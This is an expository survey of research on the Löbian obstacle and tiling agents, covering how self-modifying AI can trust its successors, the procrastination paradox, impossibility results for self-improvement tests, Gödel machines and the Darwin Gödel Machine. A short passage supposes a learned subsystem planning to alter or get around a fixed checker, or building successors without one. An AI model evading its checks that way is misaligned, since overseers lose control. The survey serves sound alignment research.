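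This is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. They called agents that avoid it "tiling agents". *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a draft of their paper, explains that a tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the generations form a repeating pattern.

The robot could avoid the obstacle if it could predict its successor. It would run the new software on every possible observation, collect the proofs that the new suggester found, and check them. It would not need to assume soundness, because it could use each proof to prove the statement itself. The obstacle concerns proofs that the robot has not seen, and the Vingean principle explains why there will always be some.

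### A chain of robots that might explode

*A simple model of the Löbstacle* shows how this kind of distrust leads to a bad decision. Robots numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on act in turn, and each can continue, quit or explode. Quitting is worth 0 and exploding is worth −10. If robot n continues, it gets 1/2ⁿ plus whatever the next robot's choice is worth. If they all continue, robot 0 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

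All the robots use Peano Arithmetic. Each one has a list of claims of the form "this action is worth at least u", in decreasing order of u, and takes the first action whose claim it can prove.

Suppose the first claim on robot 1's list is "exploding is worth at least 5". Exploding is worth −10, so if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, robot 1 will not find a proof and will not explode. But if Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, robot 1 would find a proof at once and explode. Robot 0 can't prove that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so it can't rule this out. For all it can prove, continuing is worth only 1 − 10 = −9. It can prove that quitting is worth 0, so it quits and gives up a payoff it could safely have had.

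The robots can trust each other if they use a different list. Suppose every robot first considers the claim that continuing is worth at least a certain amount, set slightly below the value of continuing forever. If Peano Arithmetic proves that all the robots continue, it also proves this first claim for each of them, and so they all continue. The statement "all the robots continue" therefore follows from its own provability. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so the robots continue and each can prove that the others will.

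Löb's theorem can also create trust between agents that share a theory, but this depends on the order in which they consider their options. If a robot has to consider exploding before it reaches a correct claim about continuing, the trust disappears. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* concludes that such arguments are not a robust basis for judging successors.

The obstacle also affects a well-known design for a self-improving program, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it has proved that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a suggester-verifier agent. For the reason above, it can't show that a successor with the same theory will be reliable. It also has trouble showing that any alternative is strictly better than its fallback, because it can't prove that its theory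 is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the verifier could approve anything, and with a lucky suggestion it might approve the best possible policy, which no alternative could improve on.

### The procrastination paradox

Since we believe that ZFC is sound, we might look for a way to give the robot step 2 without the inconsistency. A simple example shows what can go wrong. A robot wants someone to press a button, and doesn't care when. Every minute it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation a minute later, with the same program. Its fallback is to press the button.

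Suppose the robot trusts its own proofs. Its suggester can offer the following argument for waiting:

1. If I wait now, then in the next minute I will either press the button or wait again.
2. I will wait again only if I have proved that someone will still press the button later.
3. Whatever I prove is true.
4. So if I wait now, someone will press the button in any case, and waiting is as good as pressing.

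The verifier accepts the argument and the robot waits. A minute later nothing has changed, so the suggester can offer the same argument again. If this happens every minute, the robot never presses the button, even though it proves each time that the button will get pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who always plans to do a task later.

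A robot that uses ZFC can't take the third step. It has no proof that waiting is good enough, so it falls back on pressing the button. The weakness that stops it from approving harmless rewrites also keeps it from putting off the task forever. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

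One attempted solution is to give the robot a different theory each minute, where each theory proves that the next one is sound, so that no theory has to prove its own soundness. But *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an endless series extends Peano Arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then none of them is true of the ordinary whole numbers.

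To see why, let Tₙ be the robot's theory in minute n, and suppose the robot presses the button in that minute unless Tₙ proves that it will do so later. Tₙ can prove that in minute n + 1 the robot will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that it will press it later. Since Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, it proves that the robot will press the button at some point after minute n. This holds for every n, so the robot never presses the button, and every Tₙ has proved something false.

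The theories may still be consistent. At any given minute, the robot has only observed that it hasn't pressed the button yet, which doesn't contradict the claim that it will press it later. These theories have only what logicians call nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a model the robot does press the button, but at a minute numbered by one of the extra numbers, which no real clock ever reaches.

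The paradox arises only when the goal has no deadline and achieving it later is worth as much as achieving it now. If the button loses 1% of its value every minute, pressing it a minute from now is worth only 99% as much as pressing it now. The robot can no longer show that waiting is as good, so it presses. If its battery will run out after 100 minutes, it knows that in the last minute it will have no later self to rely on, and a series of 100 theories that each trust the next can be sound. A designer could therefore avoid the paradox by choosing the robot's goals carefully. But some reasonable goals, such as "never damage the building", have no natural deadline, and there is little reason to rely on a principle of trust for these goals if it proves a falsehood about the button.

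### Could the robot manage without the general principle?

An engineer who verifies software might object that the robot can prove each particular rewrite is safe, so it doesn't need to trust its theory in general. Engineers already prove useful properties of complicated programs, and the robot can choose rewrites that are easy to check.

This works for some rewrites. Suppose the new software differs from the old only in using a faster method to sort a list. The robot can prove that both methods give the same result for every list. If its fallback is to keep its present software, this proof shows that the change does no harm, without assuming that T is sound. But if its fallback is to stand still, it must also show that its present software is at least as good as standing still, which requires step 2 again.

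Some general safety properties don't depend on the successor's reasoning either. For example, the robot might check that the last part of the new program limits the arm to 20 centimetres per second, whatever the rest of the program computes. This check covers all of the successor's actions, and it is consistent with the Vingean principle because the robot doesn't have to know what those actions will be.

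However, such a limiter can't enforce the property that every action will be at least as good as the fallback, because that depends on the successor's reasons for acting. The problem is harder with a long line of successors, because the first robot can't examine the design of the millionth, which may rely on principles that the first doesn't understand. It has to reason that each robot in the line approves only safe successors, and therefore that the last one is safe. Requiring a proof that each rewrite is safe doesn't avoid the problem, because the suggester-verifier robot already does this. We find the rule reassuring because we believe that a rewrite is safe if there is a proof that it is, but the robot can't use that belief about its successors.

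*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* replies that the robot must already believe its logic is sound in order to act on any of its conclusions, even though it can't prove this within the logic. It can then extend the same belief to proofs that other agents find.

This is a fair description of how mathematicians treat each other's proofs, but the difficulty remains in another form. If the robot uses its belief that T is sound as a premise when it judges successors, it can approve a successor that acts only on proofs in T, but not one that uses the same premise to approve its own successors, because that reasoning goes beyond T. Extending the premise to cover such reasoning runs into Löb's theorem again. If the robot never states the belief as a premise, a verifier that accepts only proofs can't use it.

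The robot might also rely on ordinary evidence, as people do. Someone deciding to take a course or change jobs has good reason to expect that they will still be sensible afterwards, though they have no formal proof. The robot could test its new software in a simulator, try it on a few blocks, and keep the old version in case something goes wrong.

The main reply is that a self-improving machine may need much more confidence than this. If each rewrite has a 99.99% chance of being harmless, and the risks are independent, the chance that 10,000 rewrites in a row are all harmless is only about 37%. Fallenstein and Soares think it likely that self-improving machines will use some kind of formal logic to become very confident of a property of their successors' code. The reply is less convincing if people can notice a bad rewrite and undo it, because 99.99% may then be plenty, and tests are a sensible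 way to reach it. The calculation is much more worrying if a single bad rewrite could remove the means of undoing it.

### How far the problem depends on proofs

Researchers who study the obstacle don't expect a real machine to act only on formal proofs. According to MIRI, proofs are the best formal model currently available of how an agent could reason abstractly about its successors. This raises the question of which parts of the problem remain under a different model.

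The strict form of the obstacle depends on proofs, because Löb's theorem concerns what a theory can prove and the suggester-verifier robot acts only on proof. A robot that is 99% confident that its theory is sound could approve a successor and accept the remaining risk. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

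But the procrastination paradox still arises after the change, because the argument for waiting requires only that an agent have enough trust in its later self's reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares note that the probabilistic logic of Christiano and his colleagues, developed partly to avoid the obstacle, leads to the paradox in almost the same form.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reconstructs the paradox without formal logic. Each robot in an endless line asks a reflective oracle for the probability that a later robot will press a button. The robot must press the button itself if the probability is less than 1, and may press it or not if the probability is exactly 1. Let Bₙ be the program that returns 1 if robot n or any later robot presses the button. It checks robot n first, and if that robot doesn't press, it uses the oracle to get the answer that Bₙ₊₁ would return.

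Now suppose that the oracle treats every Bₙ as certain to return 1, and that no robot presses the button. Each robot is following its rule, because the oracle gives a probability of 1 that a later robot will press the button. Each Bₙ returns 1 because it copies the answer of Bₙ₊₁, and no answer is ever checked against whether a robot presses the button. The rules would also allow an oracle under which every robot presses it, so the robots' consistency with each other doesn't determine whether the task gets done.

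If agents use probabilities instead of proofs, the theorem that rules out trust no longer applies, but this doesn't show when trust is justified. Armstrong's observation came without a proof that probabilistic agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for expected-utility maximisers, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

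## What weaker trust in successors can be justified?

A robot that acts only on proofs can't approve a successor by assuming that whatever its own theory proves is true. It may still be able to justify weaker trust, for example by limiting its successors to weaker theories or by relying on their proofs only about certain subjects. Some of these proposals allow an endless line of successors, while others allow only a fixed number.

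### Counting down

Here, one theory trusts another if it proves that whatever the other proves is true. A consistent theory of the relevant kind cannot trust itself, but it can trust a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ adds axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the corresponding axioms for T₁, and so on. Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a certain very large set.

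A robot that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ has an axiom that supplies the missing step. It can also assert that every later robot in the line will prove only truths, because T₆ proves this about T₅, T₇ implies that what T₆ proves is true, and so on for the later theories. But after seven rewrites the robot is using ZFC, and it can't justify another rewrite in the same way.

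The successors lose very little mathematics, but they eventually lose the ability to approve successors of their own. Starting at level one million only postpones this. We could combine all the numbered theories into one theory that trusts each of them, but the first successor would have to pick one of the numbered theories, and later successors would move down the levels from there. Higher ordinals don't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

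### Counting up

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried a series in which theory 0 trusts theory 1, theory 1 trusts theory 2, and so on without end. The definition looks circular, because each theory is defined by referring to the next. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one series of theories fits such a definition. The more serious problem is that theories in such a series prove falsehoods, as the example of the robot with the button showed. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* confirms that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's series is consistent but unsound.

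Fallenstein's note, which describes work with Paul Christiano, gives an infinite sequence of sound theories. Each theory trusts the next only about claims that a condition holds at every time, where a program can check the condition at any given time.

"The arm never hits the wall" has this form if a program can simulate the robot's world. Suppose a theory proves this claim, but the arm hits the wall in, say, minute 500. A simulation of the first 500 minutes shows the collision, and its steps give a proof in the theory that the arm hits the wall. The theory then proves both the claim and its negation, so it is inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore never proves a false claim of this form. To trust the next theory about such claims, a theory only has to prove that the next one is consistent.

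"Someone eventually presses the button" does not have this form. If it is false, simulating a finite number of minutes cannot refute it, because someone might still press the button after the simulation ends. A consistent theory can therefore prove it even when it is false.

We can build a series in which each theory proves the next consistent by using a countdown that never starts. Let C₁ be the claim that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, C₂ the claim that Peano Arithmetic plus C₁ is consistent, and so on. Let C₀, and C with any negative number, be a trivial truth. The nth theory is Peano Arithmetic plus this axiom:

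> If ZFC proves a contradiction, and m is the lowest code of such a proof, then Cₘ₋ₙ is true.

If ZFC is consistent, there is no such m, so all these axioms are true. The nth theory can prove the next one consistent by considering two cases.

- **There is no m.** Then ZFC is consistent. Since ZFC proves all the axioms of the next theory, that theory is consistent too.
- **There is an m.** The nth theory can check the codes up to n and find no contradiction, so m is greater than n. Its axiom then gives Cₘ₋ₙ, which means that Peano Arithmetic plus Cₘ₋ₙ₋₁ is consistent. Given m, the next theory's axiom amounts to exactly Cₘ₋ₙ₋₁, so the next theory is consistent.

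A similar argument covers all the later theories at once. A robot in this series can therefore assert that if any of its successors proves that something never happens, then it never happens.

The robot also has to compare its successor with its fallback. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put this comparison in the required form if the robot cares less about the distant future. Suppose utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For any number of steps t, the robot adds up each plan's weighted utilities over the first t steps, then assumes that the new plan gets the maximum at every later step and the fallback gets nothing. The new plan passes if its total is at least as high as the fallback's. It is at least as good overall exactly when it passes for every t, and each comparison is a finite calculation. Fallenstein and Soares report that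 a robot can then justify rewrites indefinitely, though they leave out some of the details.

The robot with the button behaves well under this scheme if it doesn't discount the future. It can't rely on a successor's proof that someone will eventually press the button, so it presses the button now. But it can't delegate any task whose goal is for something to happen eventually.

A known theorem, the starting point of *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025), limits how far such a series could extend its trust. It concerns 2-consistent theories, which never prove a false claim of the form "for some x, a checkable condition holds for every y". One claim of this form is "the robot eventually stops moving for good". No program can list an endless series of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent.

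### Safe for an unknown number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets every robot use the same theory. In a simplified version, the theory has a symbol k for a whole number whose value it doesn't specify, and an axiom for every formula φ:

> If k is greater than 0 and this theory proves φ(k), then φ(k − 1) is true.

Each robot acts only if it can prove that its action will keep the world safe for the next k steps. Here is how a robot can approve a successor that uses the same rule.

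1. If k is 0, there is nothing to show, because every action is safe for the next zero steps.
2. If k is greater than 0, the successor will act only if the theory proves that its action is safe for the next k steps.
3. By the axiom, the successor's action is then safe for the next k − 1 steps.
4. Installing the successor takes one step, and the robot can check that this step is safe. So installing it is safe for the next k steps.

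The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument, so the line of successors never has to end. The axiom is harmless because its conclusion is about k − 1. When k is 0, the axiom is trivially true, so everything the theory proves about k is true of 0. This makes the axiom true when k is 1, so everything the theory proves about k is true of 1, and so on for every whole number. We can therefore conclude from outside the theory that the robots will be safe for any number of steps.

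The robots can't draw this conclusion themselves, because the theory doesn't prove that k is greater than 0. If a successor proves that the valve is shut, its predecessor can conclude only that either the valve is shut or k is 0. The predecessor no longer trusts its successors' theorems in general, only as far as it needs to show that safety lasts for k steps.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, worked on a related technique called model polymorphism. They wanted to implement it in a theorem prover for higher-order logic, a program that checks every step of a proof. Such a prover can't prove that its own logic is sound without an extra assumption, so they assumed that there are sets large enough to serve as a model of that logic.

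In an interview, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Kumar said the team wanted to see how far the theory was from a working system. They chose a simulated world, Botworld, where they could check all the details. Kumar described proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection as a massive undertaking. The team built much of the infrastructure and learned what a proof and a prototype agent would require, but by this account had produced neither.

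### Acting on what is assertible

Nik Weaver proposes changing what a machine needs before it acts. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine knows that A is provable, but it can't infer A without checking the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

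The designer could tell the machine to accept "A is provable" wherever it would accept A. But the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. This seems just as good a reason to act, but the new instruction doesn't cover it. The machine might also prove that A(n) is provable for every number n, without being able to prove that A(n) is true for every n.

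Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", which means that a claim has a perfect rational justification. His axioms include the principle that if A, then A is assertible, but leave out the converse, called release, that if A is assertible, then A. He also uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every claim is either true or not true.

Without release, the sentence L, "L is not assertible", causes no contradiction. If L were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts L. So L is not true. Release would let us infer from this that L is not assertible, which would make L true after all. Weaver's system doesn't allow the step from "L is not true" to "L is not assertible".

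The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver also shows that if the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false claim of arithmetic is assertible. He then adds the rule that whenever A is a sufficient reason to act, so is "A is assertible". This rule lets the machine act on its assistant's report and on the other two kinds of proof.

*A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) restores part of release by allowing anyone who has proved that A is assertible to infer A. The system still doesn't include the general claim that this inference is correct for every A, which is the claim that causes the trouble.

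Successors that act for themselves are harder to approve than an assistant that only proves theorems. Weaver suggests forbidding the second machine to act, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. For an endless line of acting machines, he introduces a series of numbers with k₁ = k₂ + 1, k₂ = k₃ + 1, and so on. The first machine may act if it proves that the goal will then be assertible to degree k₁, and the second must prove the same for degree k₂. Degree 2 means that it is assertible that the goal is assertible. Relying on the second machine's proof adds one degree, so the first machine reaches k₂ + 1 = k₁ and can approve the second.

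No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations. If k₁ were 1,000, for example, nothing would be left for the machine after the thousandth. The equations are consistent only because any finite number of them can all be true at once. Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard and thinks this is probably unavoidable for the problem as posed. The solution also seems open to the procrastination paradox. Each machine may act by activating the next one, so the rules allow all of them to pass on the job of pressing the button.

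### Giving up positive introspection

The proof of Löb's theorem depends on a counterpart of positive introspection. Ahrenbach (2024) gives up positive introspection in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, so his agents may know something without knowing that they know it. They can still assert that everything they know is true. They also know every theorem of their logic and whatever follows from what they know.

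Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with the requirement that if an agent believes a claim, it doesn't also believe that it doesn't know the claim. A weaker version requires only that if an agent believes a claim, it doesn't know that it doesn't know the claim. He shows that Löb's theorem can't be derived in either logic.

Montague's version of the knower paradox doesn't depend on positive introspection and uses only principles that Ahrenbach keeps. Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent must be able to reason about self-referential sentences, but one such sentence, the knower sentence, makes his logic of knowledge inconsistent. *Montague's Paradox without Necessitation* (2016) argues that modal logics with the principle that whatever is known is true can lead to paradox, even though they were proved sound long ago.

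Ahrenbach's logics describe the beliefs of a single agent and don't cover how it could approve a line of successors. A robot that acts only on formal proofs couldn't adopt his solution anyway, because whenever it finds a proof, it can check that proof and so prove that it has found one.

### Expected value instead of proof

An agent that compares expected payoffs only has to see no gain in changing its successor, and doesn't need to prove that the successor is safe. Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them.

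Ordinary decision theories don't always meet this standard. Suppose a supervisor can predict the robot's choices perfectly. She tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the robot for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the robot $100, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her on heads. A policy of paying is worth $45 on average. But once the coin lands heads, a robot that considers only its present situation refuses to pay. Before the toss, the same robot would want to rewrite itself so that it pays. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen beforehand, so it pays without having to rewrite itself.

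In one version of updateless decision theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent sees no gain in rewriting itself if the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on the agent's behaviour, not on how it produces that behaviour. We learn little about trust from this result, because the agent's single decision settles everything its later selves will do.

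The main theorem concerns a version of the agent that chooses each action separately. This agent can get stuck choosing the worse option. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, even though it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. The theorem therefore needs assumptions that exclude such cases.

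Suppose a robot at one fork could solder its circuits to force itself to turn left at a second fork.

- **Limited changes.** Each modification fixes one response to one other observation, and can't force a further modification.
- **Fairness.** Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then turning left at the second fork anyway.
- **Faith in its later choice.** The robot expects the choice its later self makes to be worth at least as much as the best choice it could make for it now.
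- **Coordination.** The robot is certain that the action that looks best at the second fork by itself also fits best with its action at the first.
- **Self-knowledge.** The robot is certain that it will follow its own decision rule at the second fork, though it needn't know which way that rule will make it turn.

Fairness implies that soldering is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and some action at the second fork. The last three assumptions imply that the robot expects to do at least as well by taking an ordinary action now and leaving the second choice to its later self. So it never strictly prefers to solder. It could still be indifferent, and the theorem doesn't determine what it would do then.

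This argument holds however many later choices the robot has to trust, and the robot doesn't need to predict them. But Demski and colleagues call the restrictions on self-modification severe. They also acknowledge that faith in the later choice is a strong assumption, similar to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An agent with limited time to think would usually have to estimate how good its later choice will be, and could get it wrong.

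*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript, considers what happens if the assumptions are only approximately true. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1 and the robot undervalues its later choice by up to 0.02. If the other assumptions hold exactly, soldering can look better than the best ordinary action by at most 0.02. Errors add rather than multiply, so if doubts about coordination and self-knowledge contribute another 0.01 each, the limit is 0.04.

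The manuscript also argues that an agent that learns from repeated choices can make the average error shrink to zero. In one version, the agent has to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often. A shrinking average still allows occasional large errors, which could matter a great deal if even one bad rewrite can't be undone.

These results apply to a robot that trusts its own later choices, made with the same beliefs and the same rule. A cleverer successor would form beliefs in its own way, and the manuscript leaves that case open. Demski's later work is closer to this problem, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. He models human science as one logical inductor and progress in AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

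### Keeping one level fixed

A designer could also keep one level of the system fixed and let the robot change everything else. For example, the robot might learn new skills and replace its model of the world, while its learning algorithm and proof checker stay the same. People would decide once whether to trust the fixed part. The robot would never have to prove anything about replacing it, and could keep changing the rest indefinitely.

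The drawback is that the robot can't improve the fixed part, even if it finds a better learning algorithm or a mistake in the old one. The restriction also has to cover any machines the robot builds. Otherwise, it could leave its own checker alone and build a successor without one.

The problem is harder if the designers don't understand what the learning algorithm produces. The part that changes might come to contain a system that forms its own plans, including plans to alter or get around the fixed level. The designers would then need a reason beyond their decision to keep that level fixed to believe that it will stay in control.

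## Can a test pick out the self-modifications that are improvements?

One level a designer might keep fixed is the test that each new version of the robot's software has to pass. This test could run the new software on a set of tasks or use another AI system to review the changes, so it need not involve proofs. Ideally, the test would accept every change that makes the robot better and reject all the others.

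*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no program can correctly tell, for every possible self-modification, whether it is an improvement. The paper treats each version of an agent as a program. The test is a program V that reads the code of the current version p and a proposed version q, always stops, and returns "accept" or "reject". Each version has a true score J, which measures how good it is. J may be impossible to compute, because it can depend on what the agent would do in situations nobody has tried.

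A proposed version q is an improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). A test is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

### A candidate that reverses the verdict

The proof uses a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that immediately outputs 0, so that any program that scores 1 is an improvement on it. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that does the following:

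1. Obtain my own code.
2. Run V on the code of p and my own code.
3. Output 0 if V accepts, and 1 if V rejects.

V always stops, so q does too. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

The same argument works for any true score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another. For example, q could be robot software that drops blocks if the test accepts it and stacks them properly if the test rejects it. A second test can be right about q but will be wrong about some other candidate, as with the contrarian program at the fork.

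Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem is about properties of what programs do, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can determine from the code, in every case, whether a program has it. For a given p, "is an improvement on p" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues claim no new mathematical techniques. They count the explicit construction of q as an addition to Rice's theorem, although a standard proof of it constructs much the same program. Their results on searching and on repeated updates go further beyond the theorem.

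### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the test

Finding one improvement might be easier than judging every proposal. Suppose a program generates an endless list of proposed versions, and a search program S can read that program's code. S must always stop, returning an improvement if the list contains one and "none found" if it doesn't.

Moser and colleagues construct a list on which S fails. Every proposal after the first is p again, so only the first, q, could be an improvement. When q runs, it computes what S returns for this list, then outputs 0 if S returns q and 1 otherwise.

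- If S returns q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement.
- If S returns p, that is not an improvement either.
- If S returns "none found", then q scores 1 and S has missed it.

Letting the test toss coins doesn't help. Suppose a test accepts each improvement with probability at least 2/3, accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3, and always stops, however its coins land. Then for any given pair of programs, there is a limit on how many coins it tosses. If the limit is 10, another program can try all 1,024 sequences of tosses and accept the candidate if at least half of them lead the test to accept. This second program tosses no coins and is right about every candidate, which the first theorem rules out. A reflective oracle avoids a similar contradiction by answering at random with the right probability, such as 1/2, but the test can't do this because its probability of accepting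 must be at least 2/3 or at most 1/3.

The designer could also hide the test's code from whatever writes the proposals. This makes q much harder to build, but q still exists, so the test is not both sound and complete. Moser and colleagues add that a proposer can learn to predict a hidden test by observing which proposals pass. Their theorems don't apply to a test that consults a person, because such a test is not a program, but they also don't show that a person would do any better.

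### What limits on time and proposals restore

All these arguments need programs with no limit on their running time. Suppose instead that a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and that the search covers only the first B proposals. The search can then run p and each proposal for T steps, skip any proposal that takes too long to generate, and return the first one that scores higher than p. This procedure always stops, and it returns only improvements in the bounded score. If it skips nothing, it finds an improvement whenever one exists among the B proposals.

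The candidate that reverses the verdict now fails. To compute the verdict, it would have to run the search, which runs candidates for up to T steps, so it can't finish within T steps and scores 0. The limits don't have to be constants, as long as a program can compute them before the search begins. Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment, if there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, each step has a time limit, and all the probabilities and rewards are fractions that a program can compute.

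These limits also matter for other claims based on Rice's theorem. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that no program can correctly certify in every case whether an agent has artificial general intelligence, even if the agent runs the program on itself. The paper's definition of general intelligence already limits the agent's time and memory, so the conclusion depends on something else being unbounded, such as the range of tasks.

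### How the test score can rise while the true score falls

A test that is perfect for the bounded score can still approve a series of harmful changes. Suppose the robot has six tasks. The test counts how many it completes within a minute, while the true score counts how many it completes at all. The first version completes all six but takes more than a minute on each. Each update then brings one slow task under a minute but makes the robot fail another slow one.

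| Version | Fast tasks | Slow tasks | Failed tasks | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The test accepts all three updates, and the robot ends up completing half as many tasks as it did at the start. Moser and colleagues prove that this can happen with any even number of tasks. No program in the series refers to itself or to the test, and nobody is trying to fool the test.

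The two scores agree for version 3, so even a thorough examination of the final software would not reveal a problem with the test. Only a comparison with an earlier version reveals the loss, which is a good reason to keep the old versions. A test with a longer time limit would give the versions 6, 5, 4 and 3 points, and would reject the first update. Moser and colleagues suggest using a longer limit from time to time. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

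### Changing only after a proof

The first theorem rules out a test that is both sound and complete for all programs, but not a sound test that rejects some improvements. A test that rejects every change is sound but useless. A better test accepts a change only if it comes with a valid proof, in a sound theory, that the change is an improvement.

Such a test has to miss infinitely many improvements. Let g be a program that scores 1. Then g improves on another program exactly when that program scores 0, perhaps because it runs forever. If every such improvement had a proof, we could find out whether any given program outputs 1 by running it while searching for a proof that g is better. One or the other would eventually succeed, which would solve a problem as hard as the halting problem. If only finitely many improvements lacked a proof, we could list them and still solve the problem.

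Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed the best-known design of this cautious kind. A Gödel machine begins with axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial program, its environment and its utility function. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for a new program together with a proof of this claim:

> Switching to the new program now has higher expected utility than continuing with the present one.

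When the machine finds a proof, it switches to a new program, which can replace everything in the old software, including the part that searches for proofs. The proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing with the present program, which would include searching for better changes. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is globally optimal in this sense. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it actually requires everything the machine proves about utility to be true.

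Some of these proofs may be easy, such as a proof that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the change. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. In response to the worry about Rice's theorem, he argues that a real machine faces only a limited number of events in its lifetime. The results on bounded tests support this in principle, but the proofs could still be far too long to find. The Löbian obstacle also makes it hard for the machine to approve a new version that will rely on proofs of its own.

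### Trying changes out on benchmarks

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proven beneficial. A new tool for running tests, for example, might help an agent that uses one language model and confuse an agent that uses another. The paper's system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), tests changes on benchmarks instead.

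The DGM starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The language model itself never changes. Each round has three steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code.
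3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts more tasks.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. Promising agents attempted 60 of these problems, and the best of them attempted 200. The second benchmark, Polyglot, has tasks in several programming languages.

The DGM can add an agent to its archive even if it scores lower than its parent, so it doesn't need to identify each improvement when it appears. An agent's score only affects how often the system picks it. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents. Changes would also have been hard to judge in advance. For example, two agents introduced a way to edit parts of a file instead of replacing all of it, but one solved 23.3% of its tasks and the other 40.5%.

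After 80 rounds, Zhang and colleagues compared the first agent with the best one. They also tested the best agents with other models and on the other benchmark.

| Where the agent evolved | Where they tested it | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, same model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
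| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The full DGM did better than two simpler systems. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, and the gains soon tapered off. The other kept only the latest working version, so a bad change made later progress harder.

The results on other models and benchmarks are good evidence that the DGM found some generally useful changes. But some of the gains are smaller than they appear from the benchmark scores. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run and only 30.7% on the full benchmark. We would expect this drop if the system picks the highest scorer on a small test, because the highest score is partly due to luck.

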